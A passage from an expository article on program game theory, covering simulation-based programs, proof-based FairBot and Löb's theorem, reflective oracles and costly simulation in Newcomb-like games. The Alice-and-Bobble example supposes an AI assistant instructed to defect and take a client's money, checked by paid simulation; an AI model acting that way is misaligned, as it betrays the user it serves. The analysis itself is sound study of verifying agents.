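This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε), and the smaller one is the true probability. The chance that the tree finishes within a given number of levels starts at ε and rises as we allow more levels, but Cooper and colleagues show that it can never exceed ε/(1 − ε). If ε is 0.01, the tree finishes only about 1% of the time. The program is certain to halt only if ε is at least 1/2, but then it ignores its opponents at least half the time, which makes it a poor predictor. At exactly 1/2, its mean running time is still infinite.

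In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, it can be enough for each program to pick one of the others at random, simulate it and copy the result. Cooper and colleagues calculate that cooperation is then an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The programs don't need to know who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone.

This fails when the punishment has to target the right player. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, giving everyone 3 points, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can only move 3 points from player 2 to player 3 or the other way round. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether to punish player 2 or player 3, because player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation.

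### Sharing the random numbers

The tree grows out of control because every branch tosses its own coin. Cooper and colleagues make all the branches stop together by giving the programs a shared list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program works as follows:

1. It counts the numbers on the list before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is zero, it gives its default answer.
3. Otherwise it simulates every player's program, including its own, with one number missing from the front of the list, then with two missing, and so on up to T.
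4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and chooses its response.

A simulated program runs the same steps on a shorter list, so it computes a smaller T, and no branch can go deeper than the original T. It can't detect that numbers are missing, so it can't determine that it is in a simulation. The original program also has access to a whole history and can determine who defected first.

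The tree now always ends, but it can be very large. With three players and T = 10, one program sets off 4¹⁰ runs, or about a million, counting its own. For small ε the mean running time is again infinite. However, nearly all of the million runs are duplicates, since there are only 30 different simulations, three for each of the ten shorter lists. If the programs store each result and reuse it, the mean running time becomes finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

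Cooper and colleagues prove that their programs, given shared random numbers, can sustain any outcome in which each player gets strictly more than the minimax payoff, including outcomes that require the players to coordinate their random choices. This folk theorem is nearly as strong as Tennenholtz's and in one respect stronger.

Their example is a game between three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing, though only the first two defectors in numerical order succeed. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if at least two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does. Two pirates can therefore limit the third to 9, less than the 10 from full cooperation, so the programs can sustain cooperation by punishing any defector.

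### What happens without shared random numbers

If each program has a private list, it can still pass shortened copies to the programs it simulates, so every program still halts. But two pirates who both simulate a third may now get different results.

Pirate 1 can exploit this. Cooper and colleagues describe a program that reads a number just past the point on the list where the count stops, and defects if that number is below 3/4. When pirate 2 simulates this program, the number comes from pirate 2's list and is the same in every simulation. Pirate 2 therefore sees pirate 1 defect either at every stage or, a quarter of the time, at none. The same is true for pirate 3, independently of what pirate 2 sees.

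If the other two respond to defection by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 for defecting (with probability 3/4) or 10 for cooperating, which is 13 on average. The overall expectation is

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75

Responding with defection instead leaves pirate 1 with about 10.66 gold pieces. Either way, pirate 1 gets more than the 10 from cooperating, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium for these programs.

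Cooper and colleagues generalise this into a near-complete description of the outcomes such programs can sustain. Suppose a player deviates with probability q. Each of the others can then switch to a punishment with probability at most q, independently of one another and of whether the player really deviated. An outcome is an equilibrium only if some punishments make every such deviation unprofitable, for every q. A slightly stricter version of this condition is sufficient.

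The condition is harmless in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, because it then doesn't matter whether the punishment coincides with the offence. The folk theorem holds for such games even with private lists. The prisoner's dilemma is one such game, and so is the game in which player 1 moves points between the other two. In the latter, player 1 punishes whoever defected first, and the remaining player also defects. A player who defects with probability q gains 5q and loses at least 6q × (1 − ε), so cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is below 1/6.

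Other programs based on simulation can sometimes do better. In one example, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can keep everything or return $4. Player 2's program always returns the $4. Player 1's program runs it twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if it returns the $4 both times. If player 1 ran it only once, player 2 could raise its expected payoff from $2 to $2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time. With two checks, any chance of keeping everything lowers player 2's expected payoff. Running the program twice doesn't risk endless recursion here because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone.

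Cooper and colleagues then prove a limit on all programs that use the others' code only by running it and that don't respond to a deviation by running forever. Without shared random numbers, each such program in effect has its own random depth and can respond only to deviations at smaller depths. In the pirate example, suppose that pirate 1 defects from depth d on, where d is the largest depth that pirate 1 reaches or exceeds with probability at least 3/4. To deter this, pirate 2 has to go deeper than d with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect at those greater depths, and to deter that, pirate 1 has to go even deeper with probability at least 3/4. This is a contradiction, because d was the largest depth that pirate 1 reaches or exceeds with that probability.

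Therefore, no programs of this kind can keep all three pirates cooperating. The argument is a probabilistic version of the running-time inequalities, which required each side to run longer than the other. Nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared random numbers.

### Newcomb's problem with a grounding probability

As an illustration, we can give the predictor in Newcomb's problem the same rule:

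```
PREDICTOR(agent):
    with probability ε: forecast "one-box"
    otherwise: forecast whatever agent(PREDICTOR) chooses
```

The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if the forecast is one-boxing. The agent may run the predictor's code too, but it can't see the predictor's coin tosses and has to make its own. Four simple agents do as follows when ε is 0.01:

| Agent | Chance that the box is full | Expected payoff |
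| --- | --- | --- |
| Always one-boxes | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| Runs the predictor and copies its forecast | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| Runs the predictor and then takes both boxes | 1% | $11,000 |
| Runs the predictor and does the opposite | about 50% | about $503,000 |

The agent that copies the forecast is in the same position as GROUNDED playing against itself. The predictor runs the agent, which runs the predictor, and so on until one run of the predictor stops the recursion and forecasts one-boxing. Every agent and predictor run above it repeats that answer, so the box is always full. On average, the chain contains 100 runs of the predictor.

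The agent that simulates the predictor and then takes both boxes learns nothing useful. Whenever the predictor runs this agent, it sees two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The box is full only if the predictor stops at once, which gives the agent

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

This is also what an agent expects from two-boxing against a predictor with 99% accuracy. But here the predictor is never wrong about an agent that always one-boxes. A smaller ε makes the predictor more accurate but slower. With ε = 0.1, the average chain has 10 runs of the predictor, and the two-boxer expects $101,000. With ε = 0.001, the average chain has 1,000 runs, and the two-boxer expects $2,000.

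The agent that does the opposite is CONTRARY, which defeats every predictor that always stops and uses no randomness. This predictor always stops too, but CONTRARY's simulation makes different coin tosses from the real predictor, so it doesn't reveal the real forecast. Let f be the probability that the box is full. CONTRARY one-boxes with probability 1 − f, so

f = ε + (1 − ε) × (1 − f)

which gives f = 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.5025. The forecast matches the choice about half the time. If CONTRARY could read the predictor's random numbers as well as its code, it could reproduce the real forecast and make it wrong every time. Shared random numbers help players who want to cooperate, but a predictor facing an agent like CONTRARY has to keep its own secret.

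## Predicting the agent without running it

A predictor can also avoid the chain of simulations by never running the agent. For example, if an agent's code does a trillion-step calculation, throws the result away and then one-boxes, a predictor can forecast the choice by proving that the agent one-boxes.

The proof has to be formal so that a program can check it. A formal proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Most work on this subject uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA is only about numbers, but we can encode a program and the record of its run as numbers, so we can write "this agent one-boxes" as a statement of arithmetic. The simplest proof-based predictor goes through all possible texts, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a proof of that statement.

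An agent can use the same method on the predictor, for instance by one-boxing only if it can prove that the opaque box is full. Surprisingly, this does not bring back the endless regress, even though what each side does depends on what it can prove about the other.

### Two programs that look for proofs

Barasz and colleagues worked this out for the prisoner's dilemma, which they consider analogous to Newcomb's problem when the players can read each other's code. Their program is called FairBot:

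```
FairBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent(FairBot) = "cooperate"
    if there is one: return "cooperate"
    otherwise: return "defect"
```

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. As long as everything provable in PA is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when there is a proof that the opponent cooperates.

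It is less obvious that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that they cooperate, each finds it and cooperates, which makes the proved statement true. If there is no such proof, both defect, which also seems consistent. Most people expect both searches to fail because neither program has an instruction to go first. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two programs like these would do, and that without hints all of them got it wrong at first.

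### Löb's theorem

The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. Write □P for the statement "P has a proof in PA", which is itself a statement of arithmetic. Write PA ⊢ P when PA does in fact prove P. Löb's theorem is then

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

In words, if PA proves that P would be true if it were provable, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only when it already proves P, even though anyone who trusts PA believes □P → P for every P. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If PA proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true", it would also prove the hypothesis, which is false. Taking P to be "0 = 1" gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

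The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as CONTRARY refers to its own code. L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". We assume that PA proves □P → P and argue as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → P is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. If L is provable, so is □L, because PA can verify any given proof line by line.
3. Together, these give a proof of P. We have therefore shown that □L → □P.
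4. By assumption □P → P, so □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so we have just proved L.
6. Since L is provable, □L holds, and step 4 gives P.

All of these steps can take place inside PA, so the result is a proof of P in PA.

### Why the two FairBots cooperate

Suppose two people have written FairBot separately. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so we can read off from the code that

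□A → B and □B → A

Now suppose that there is a proof of "A and B". Then A and B each have a proof, so both programs find what they are looking for and both cooperate. Therefore

□(A and B) → (A and B)

PA proves this last line because it follows from the code. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves "A and B", so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The two texts don't have to match. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programs can be written in different programming languages and can even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms can prove everything provable in some shared system where this argument works.

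The outcome, however, depends on which statement the programs try to prove. Oesterheld explained to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. Two programs that each look for a proof that the other defects, and defect if they find one, will both defect by the same argument. Filan compared the proof to a self-fulfilling prophecy, which the programmer has to set up to produce the good outcome.

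Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specified a proof system in full and settled the open problem of what happens when the two kinds of program meet. Exchanging the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so if the exchange leaves proof lengths unchanged, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have a proof that its opponent cooperates, but the opponent, having found its own proof, would defect, making what FairBot proved false. So both searches fail, FairBot defects and the more trusting program cooperates.

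Like GROUNDED, the program with grounding probability ε, FairBot cooperates even with unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which requires a second proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. In searching for this second proof, PrudentBot may also use the axiom that PA is consistent. Without that axiom, it couldn't prove that FairBot defects against the constant defector, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that the constant defector cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against unconditional cooperators. Its two proof searches don't branch into an endless tree, as two simulations can.

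### Putting a limit on the length of proofs

FairBot as described can't quite be written as a program, because no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists, and an unlimited search never ends if there is no proof to find. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, checks only proofs of at most k characters and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates. He counts characters instead of lines because even a three-line proof can contain a line too long to fit in any computer.

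Löb's theorem doesn't automatically survive this change. Steps 2 and 3 of its proof turn one proof into a longer one, which may exceed the limit. Critch therefore had to prove a new version. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate". Roughly, his theorem is

If ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some number K, ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

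Here f(k) is the length of proof that is enough to make p(k) true, and it must grow fast enough for the argument to fit within it. Writing the number k takes about log₂ k characters, and showing inside the system that an n-character proof exists takes some larger number, E(n). Critch requires f(k) to eventually outgrow E applied to any fixed multiple of log₂ k. He expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed proof system, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log₂ k.

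FairBotₖ easily meets that condition, because f(k) is k. When k is a million, log₂ k is only about 20. So two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate after a finite search once k is large enough. If k is too small, both defect. Critch proves the same result for any two programs that cooperate whenever they find such a proof, even if their code and limits differ, as long as each allows longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer.

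The theorem guarantees only that some threshold K exists. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit value as an open problem. The argument also needs the proof system itself to prove that f outgrows the other lengths, and Levine asks for someone to show this for a specific system before calculating K. Duclaux and colleagues have formalised programs with limited proof searches in the proof checker Lean 4, but some of their results are conditional on open questions about proof lengths. There is therefore stronger support for the claim that such programs can cooperate than for any estimate of the proof length they need.

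Critch also sees a problem for CDT here. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. What one prints can't affect what the other prints, so in causal terms each would gain a point by printing "defect". But a program that did so would be a different program, and its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates. A defender of CDT can accept this, because submitting FairBot causes the opponent's search to succeed. CDT can therefore recommend submitting it, just as CDT recommends binding oneself to one-box before the predictor examines the agent.

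### What a proof search costs

The time a blind proof search takes grows exponentially with the length of the shortest proof, whereas the time a full simulation takes grows with the agent's running time. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 30ᴸ texts of length L, so each extra character makes the search 30 times longer. Twenty characters are barely enough to state what the agent does, yet a computer that checked a trillion texts a second would need about 11 billion years to get through the roughly 3.5 × 10²⁹ texts of that length.

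However, a very long computation may have a short proof. For the agent that throws away the result of its trillion-step calculation, a proof that it one-boxes only has to show that the calculation eventually stops and that the next instruction is to one-box. This might take a few thousand characters, and hardly more if the calculation took a trillion times as many steps. Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as closely related, since the record of a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the program does. The shortest proof therefore needn't be much longer than that record, and it can be far shorter.

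But a short proof can be very hard to find. A blind search for a thousand-character proof has to go through about 30¹⁰⁰⁰ texts. A practical predictor would need a good idea of where to look, as human mathematicians have, or would need to be given the proof. Checking a proof takes little computation, because it mostly involves comparing pieces of text. An agent that benefits from a forecast of one-boxing could therefore publish a proof along with its code, and the predictor would only have to check it.

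No search strategy can be fast for every agent. If the agents in the time hierarchy theorem all had short proofs that were easy to find, searching for those proofs would always predict them quickly and correctly, which the theorem rules out.

Failed searches take especially long. FairBotₖ can stop as soon as it finds a proof, but against a defector it has to check every text up to length k before it defects. Filan liked that the time a proof-based program needs to cooperate with its copy doesn't depend on ε, whereas GROUNDED's time does. But for a blind search that fixed time could be far longer than the age of the universe, so GROUNDED is much faster at any ordinary value of ε.

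CONTRARY, the agent that computes the forecast and does the opposite, also defeats a proof-based predictor. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing if it finds a proof of at most k characters that CONTRARY one-boxes, and forecasts two-boxing otherwise. It can't find such a proof, because CONTRARY would then take both boxes and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails, the predictor forecasts two-boxing, and CONTRARY one-boxes. The record of CONTRARY's run proves that it one-boxes, but that record includes the whole failed search, and every proof of this fact is longer than k characters. The predictor hasn't proved anything false, but it has wrongly treated the absence of a short proof as evidence of two-boxing.

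Oesterheld, who likes the proof-based approach, asked in the interview what programs one can prove things about in practice. Filan answered that the proofs stand in for accurate but unproved beliefs, and that one hopes something like Löb's theorem still holds for these. Nobody has shown that it does in general, although methods such as logical induction give precise ways to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

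### When one program simulates and the other proves

Two programmers who never talk might choose different methods, so it matters whether the methods work together. Oesterheld showed in his 2022 note that GROUNDED and FairBot cooperate. Let G be the statement that GROUNDED cooperates with FairBot, and F the statement that FairBot cooperates with GROUNDED.

- If G is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so □G → F.
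- If FairBot cooperates, so does GROUNDED, whether it gives its default answer or copies what it sees. So F → G.

Together these give □G → G. By Löb's theorem G is provable, so FairBot cooperates, and GROUNDED does too. (To express this in PA, Oesterheld treats GROUNDED's coin tosses as a list of random bits that the program reads.)

In this match, GROUNDED runs FairBot at most once and FairBot never runs GROUNDED, so there is no long chain of simulations. However, simulating FairBot includes its whole proof search, so GROUNDED has to do that computation in addition to its own.

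The original PrudentBot doesn't cooperate with GROUNDED. It requires a proof that the opponent defects against a constant defector, but GROUNDED cooperates with everyone at least a fraction ε of the time. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against the constant defector with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. When ε is 0.01, they cooperate at a threshold of 0.99. At 0.995, PrudentBot always defects and GROUNDED cooperates only 1% of the time.

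Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, defects against all of these programs, and they defect against it. Any two of these others cooperate when ε is at most 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε, and each such pair is a Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld's proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length. With such limits, FairBot would have to search far enough to find the proof of G, and he notes that PrudentBot's limits raise some open problems.

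### Reflective oracles

Proof search lets two programs predict each other in some cases, but it fails against CONTRARY. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) asked what kind of predictor could handle every such case. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions, which may include questions no program could answer itself. The best-known example determines whether a given ordinary program will stop. It can't in general predict two players who both consult it, because they are no longer ordinary programs.

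A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question names a program M, which returns 0 or 1 and may toss coins, and a probability p. The question is whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If it is less than p, the oracle always answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

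Answers are independent, even when the same question is repeated. Without running M, a program can estimate M's probability as closely as it likes by asking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on.

Now let CONTRARY ask the oracle whether CONTRARY one-boxes with probability greater than 1/2, then take both boxes if the answer is yes and one-box if the answer is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that CONTRARY one-boxes with probability 1 − x.

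If x is above 1/2, CONTRARY one-boxes with probability below 1/2, so the oracle must always answer no. That makes x equal to 0, a contradiction. If x is below 1/2, the same reasoning makes x equal to 1, which is also a contradiction. The only remaining value is x = 1/2. CONTRARY then one-boxes with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule lets the oracle toss a fair coin, which makes x equal to 1/2 again, so this value is a fixed point. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that every reflective oracle must answer this question this way.

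Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem asks the same oracle the same question and fills the opaque box if the answer is yes. The answer it receives is independent of the one CONTRARY receives, so the forecast is right half the time and CONTRARY expects $500,500. The predictor with a grounding probability gave nearly the same result. The oracle is right about CONTRARY's probabilities, but no predictor can reliably forecast an individual choice that depends on a hidden coin toss.

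An agent that copies the answer instead of reversing it has three fixed points, where it one-boxes with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. All three satisfy the rules, so different reflective oracles can give different answers. The default answer settles this kind of question in GROUNDED, and the choice of what to prove settles it in FairBot. Filan remarked that copying the opponent would work with a reflective oracle, "depending on the reflective oracle".

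Fallenstein and colleagues use these oracles to build CDT agents that can reason about one another. Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's two acts have expected utilities u₀ and u₁. The agent asks the oracle whether a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 is more likely to return 1 than 0. That probability is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better, so one question is enough to choose. The program contains the other agents, but it always stops because each of them also asks only one question.

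Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and each Nash equilibrium has some reflective oracle that produces it. In the prisoner's dilemma they defect, because defecting is always worth one more point, or 0.25 after scaling payoffs from 0–4 to 0–1. If act 1 is defecting, the program returns 1 with probability (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625, so the oracle always answers yes. Better prediction alone doesn't lead to cooperation, since these agents know each other's probabilities exactly and get 1 point each, while two FairBots, with a limited ability to prove things, get 3.

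### How much of this a computer can do

No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, even if it can toss coins. Suppose one could. A second program that tosses no coins could work through the oracle's possible tosses until it found an answer that the oracle would give more than a quarter of the time. It could do this for a question about its own output, then return the opposite of the answer it found. Since its output would be definite, the oracle would have to answer correctly every time, so the answer found would have to match the output, which is a contradiction.

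For a limited list of questions, however, a computer can find the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite list of programs that consult the oracle only about one another, up to a fixed number of times. They turn the list into a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers, so any method of finding equilibria can be used to compute them. With n questions and at most b consultations per program, the game has n × (2b + 1) players. CONTRARY asks one question once, so its game has three players.

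For the full, infinite list, the original proof showed only that a reflective oracle exists. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the oracle's true probabilities. We can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, but we can't know how far off that guess is. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish this from the stronger property that a program can reach any precision we choose in advance. A predictor that has to fill the boxes by noon could use its latest guess, with no guarantee about its accuracy. Not all reflective oracles are limit-computable, because an oracle may use any probability between 0 and 1 in a tie, and there are more such probabilities than programs.

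Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to programs with more than two possible outputs. They use it to solve the long-standing problem in game theory of finding a large class of strategies where players who learn from experience can assign some probability to the other players' actual strategies, even though the others are learning too. Using limit-computable strategies, their players learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium even when they don't initially know the game. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a related kind of oracle exists for agents whose possible worlds contain other agents using the same prediction method.

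Prediction by these methods still takes a lot of computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a version of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, that uses a reflective oracle. This agent still has unlimited computing power, which the paper identifies as the main serious limitation.

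## When each simulation has a price

Proofs about oracles assume that computation is free. A real predictor has to pay for computing time, so before working out how to simulate an agent, it has to decide whether the prediction is worth the money.

### Charging for computation

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) starts with a bet on whether a random odd number with n binary digits is prime. A player wins $2 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for declining to answer. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. But for large enough n, most people would take the dollar, because the computing time would cost more than the extra dollar they could win.

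In their model, each player chooses a program, and the payoff depends on what the programs do and how much computation they use. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. Suppose a program loses 2 points if it randomises and 1 if it doesn't. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed choice scores at least as well as randomising before these deductions and loses one point less, so randomising is never a best reply. But two fixed choices are never best replies to each other, so the game has no equilibrium.

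In Halpern and Pass's model, players don't lose utility for working out which program is best. A predictor in this model would therefore lose utility for simulating an agent, but not for deciding whether to simulate it.

In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) multiplies a program's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the program takes and δ is slightly below 1, so slower programs receive less. Fortnow suggests a δ of 1 − 10⁻¹², which leaves a program with about 37% of its payoff after a trillion steps. Programs that never stop, such as two that simulate each other forever, get nothing.

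This gives an equilibrium to a game that otherwise has none. Two players each name a whole number, and the larger number wins $100, with a tie splitting the money. Ordinarily, each player would want to name a larger number. Fortnow's programs read each other's code. Each names 1 if the opponent's program is the expected one. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program and names a number one higher than its answer. A different program would either lose or run forever, so both players submit the expected programs and get almost $50 each. Neither program runs a simulation in this equilibrium, because the threat of one is enough to deter both players from switching.

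### Paying to learn the other player's move

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do and then choose the best reply. The other player doesn't know whether this has happened.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to defect and take everything. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, and she then trusts it only if it cooperates in the simulation. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's listed first.

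| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. With it, she still walks out in some equilibria, and in these the AI defects with a probability of at least 72%. Simulation would then reveal a cooperative AI at most 28% of the time, which is worth at most 0.28 × 25 = 7 to Alice, so she has no reason to pay for it.

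In the other kind of equilibrium, Alice sometimes simulates the AI and sometimes trusts it blindly. Let b be the probability that she trusts it blindly. Bobble gets 25 from cooperating and 150 × b from defecting. These are equal when b is 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6. Now let d be the probability that the AI defects. Alice's expected payoffs are

trusting blindly: 25 × (1 − d) − 100 × d

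simulating: 25 × (1 − d) − 7

These are equal when d is 0.07. The AI therefore defects 7% of the time, Alice expects $16,250, and Bobble expects $25,000. Both do better than if Alice walked out, although Alice usually pays for a simulation and the AI is still not fully trustworthy.

Alice simulates with probability 5/6 at any price between $0 and $20,000, because that probability depends only on Bobble's incentive to defect. The price changes how often Bobble defects. At $1,000 per simulation, Bobble defects 1% of the time and Alice expects $23,750. Above $20,000, she never simulates and walks out.

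This equilibrium also requires that Alice can randomise without lowering her payoff. She gets the same expected payoff from simulating and trusting blindly, so if randomising carried any penalty, as in Halpern and Pass's version of rock-paper-scissors, she would choose one outright. Bobble would respond by always cooperating or always defecting, and the only equilibrium left would be the one where she walks out.

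### When simulation helps and when it harms

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation helps whenever a lack of trust is the only obstacle. Suppose both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action first. Then, except in games with certain payoff ties, cheap enough simulation creates a new equilibrium, with some simulation, that both players prefer to all the old ones.

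In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can also hurt the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary. Consider this game, in which the row player can simulate the column player:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which earns one point more than Right whatever the row player does. The row player then plays Down and gets 2. But a column player who expects to be simulated can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and reply with Up. The column player then gets 2 instead of 1, and the row player gets 1 instead of 2.

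Cheap simulation can leave both players worse off when one of them needs to keep a secret. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a joint project, after which one of them locks the profits in an account with a four-letter password. The other partner has almost no chance of guessing it, and a wrong guess leads to prison. But if the other partner can cheaply simulate the choice of password, the money isn't safe, so the first partner refuses to start the project.

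The best price may even lie between free and prohibitive. An appendix to *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* describes a case in which Bob chooses between a joint project like this one and a guessing game that is unfair to Alice. If simulation is free, Alice can cheat Bob in the project. If it costs too much, Bob always chooses the unfair game. At a price of 101, simulation is worth buying as protection against the unfair game but too expensive just for cheating in the project. Alice still has to simulate some of the time to keep Bob honest, and when she does, she sometimes cheats him.

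### Learning only the probabilities

Alice's simulation reveals the AI's exact action, even if the AI chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a weaker kind that reveals only the probability of each action. In the paper's trust game, Alice and Bob get $20,000 each if Bob's robot cooperates, and Alice loses $100,000 to Bob if it defects. A simulation costs $2,000.

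If Bob's robot always cooperated, Bob could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can lower this probability to 100/120, or about 83.3%, where Alice's expected payoff from trusting the robot is zero. When she decides whether to trust it, she has already paid for the simulation, so the price no longer affects her choice. But if she foresees this, she won't pay $2,000 for an expected gain of nothing. So she never simulates, and the players are back in the original game, where she walks out.

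A predictor in Newcomb's problem could have the same trouble. Suppose it learns only the agent's probabilities and fills the opaque box if one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing. An agent that takes both boxes 49% of the time always finds $1 million in the opaque box and has an expected payoff of $1,000,490.

The weaker simulation becomes useful if Alice can also trust the robot partially. Suppose partial trust earns each player $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs Alice $25,000 if it defects. Bob now won't lower the robot's cooperation probability below 75/85, or about 88.2%, because Alice would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. At this probability, Alice profits from trusting the robot. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88.2% robot, but 8% of the time at this simulation price he submits one that always defects. Alice either simulates or trusts partially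 without simulating. Both players expect a profit.

Revealing less can also be an advantage. A simulator that learns only probabilities doesn't learn a randomly generated password, so the partners from the earlier example can go ahead with their project.

### Simulations that everyone watches

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), two agents about to play a prisoner's dilemma first watch a shared simulation of themselves playing it. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs. A single simulation does not make them cooperate, because agents who have watched one know they are real and therefore defect.

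The simulated agents must therefore have a simulation to watch too, and so on. At each level the device has, say, a 1% chance of stopping, which ends the chain as the grounding probability does in GROUNDED. Any agent about to choose may be in a simulation that others are watching. The game is equivalent to a repeated game that continues with probability 99% after each round, so the usual folk theorem for repeated games applies, with any number of players.

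A price on each simulation can limit how many the agents can run. Suppose the device can run at most three, one inside another, and starts each with probability 0.8. All three run with probability 0.8³, or about 51%, and agents who have watched three know that they are real. They defect, and cooperation unravels as it did with a fixed depth limit. Kovarik and colleagues note that a limited budget can still help in some other games, because repeating those games a fixed number of times can also help.

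### A predictor that rarely simulates

Alice doesn't need to check the AI every time, and a predictor in Newcomb's problem can save far more. Suppose it works as follows:

```
PREDICTOR(agent):
    with probability s: simulate agent and forecast its choice
    otherwise: forecast "one-box"
```

This is the earlier predictor with grounding probability ε = 1 − s, but now we want s to be as small as possible to save money.

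An agent that one-boxes always gets $1,000,000. An agent that two-boxes finds the million unless the predictor simulates it, so it expects

(1 − s) × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × s

One-boxing is better when s is greater than 0.001. If one simulation costs $10,000, the figures are:

| s | Expected payoff from two-boxing | Predictor's average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
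| 0.1 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | $991,000 | $100 |
| 0.002 | $999,000 | $20 |

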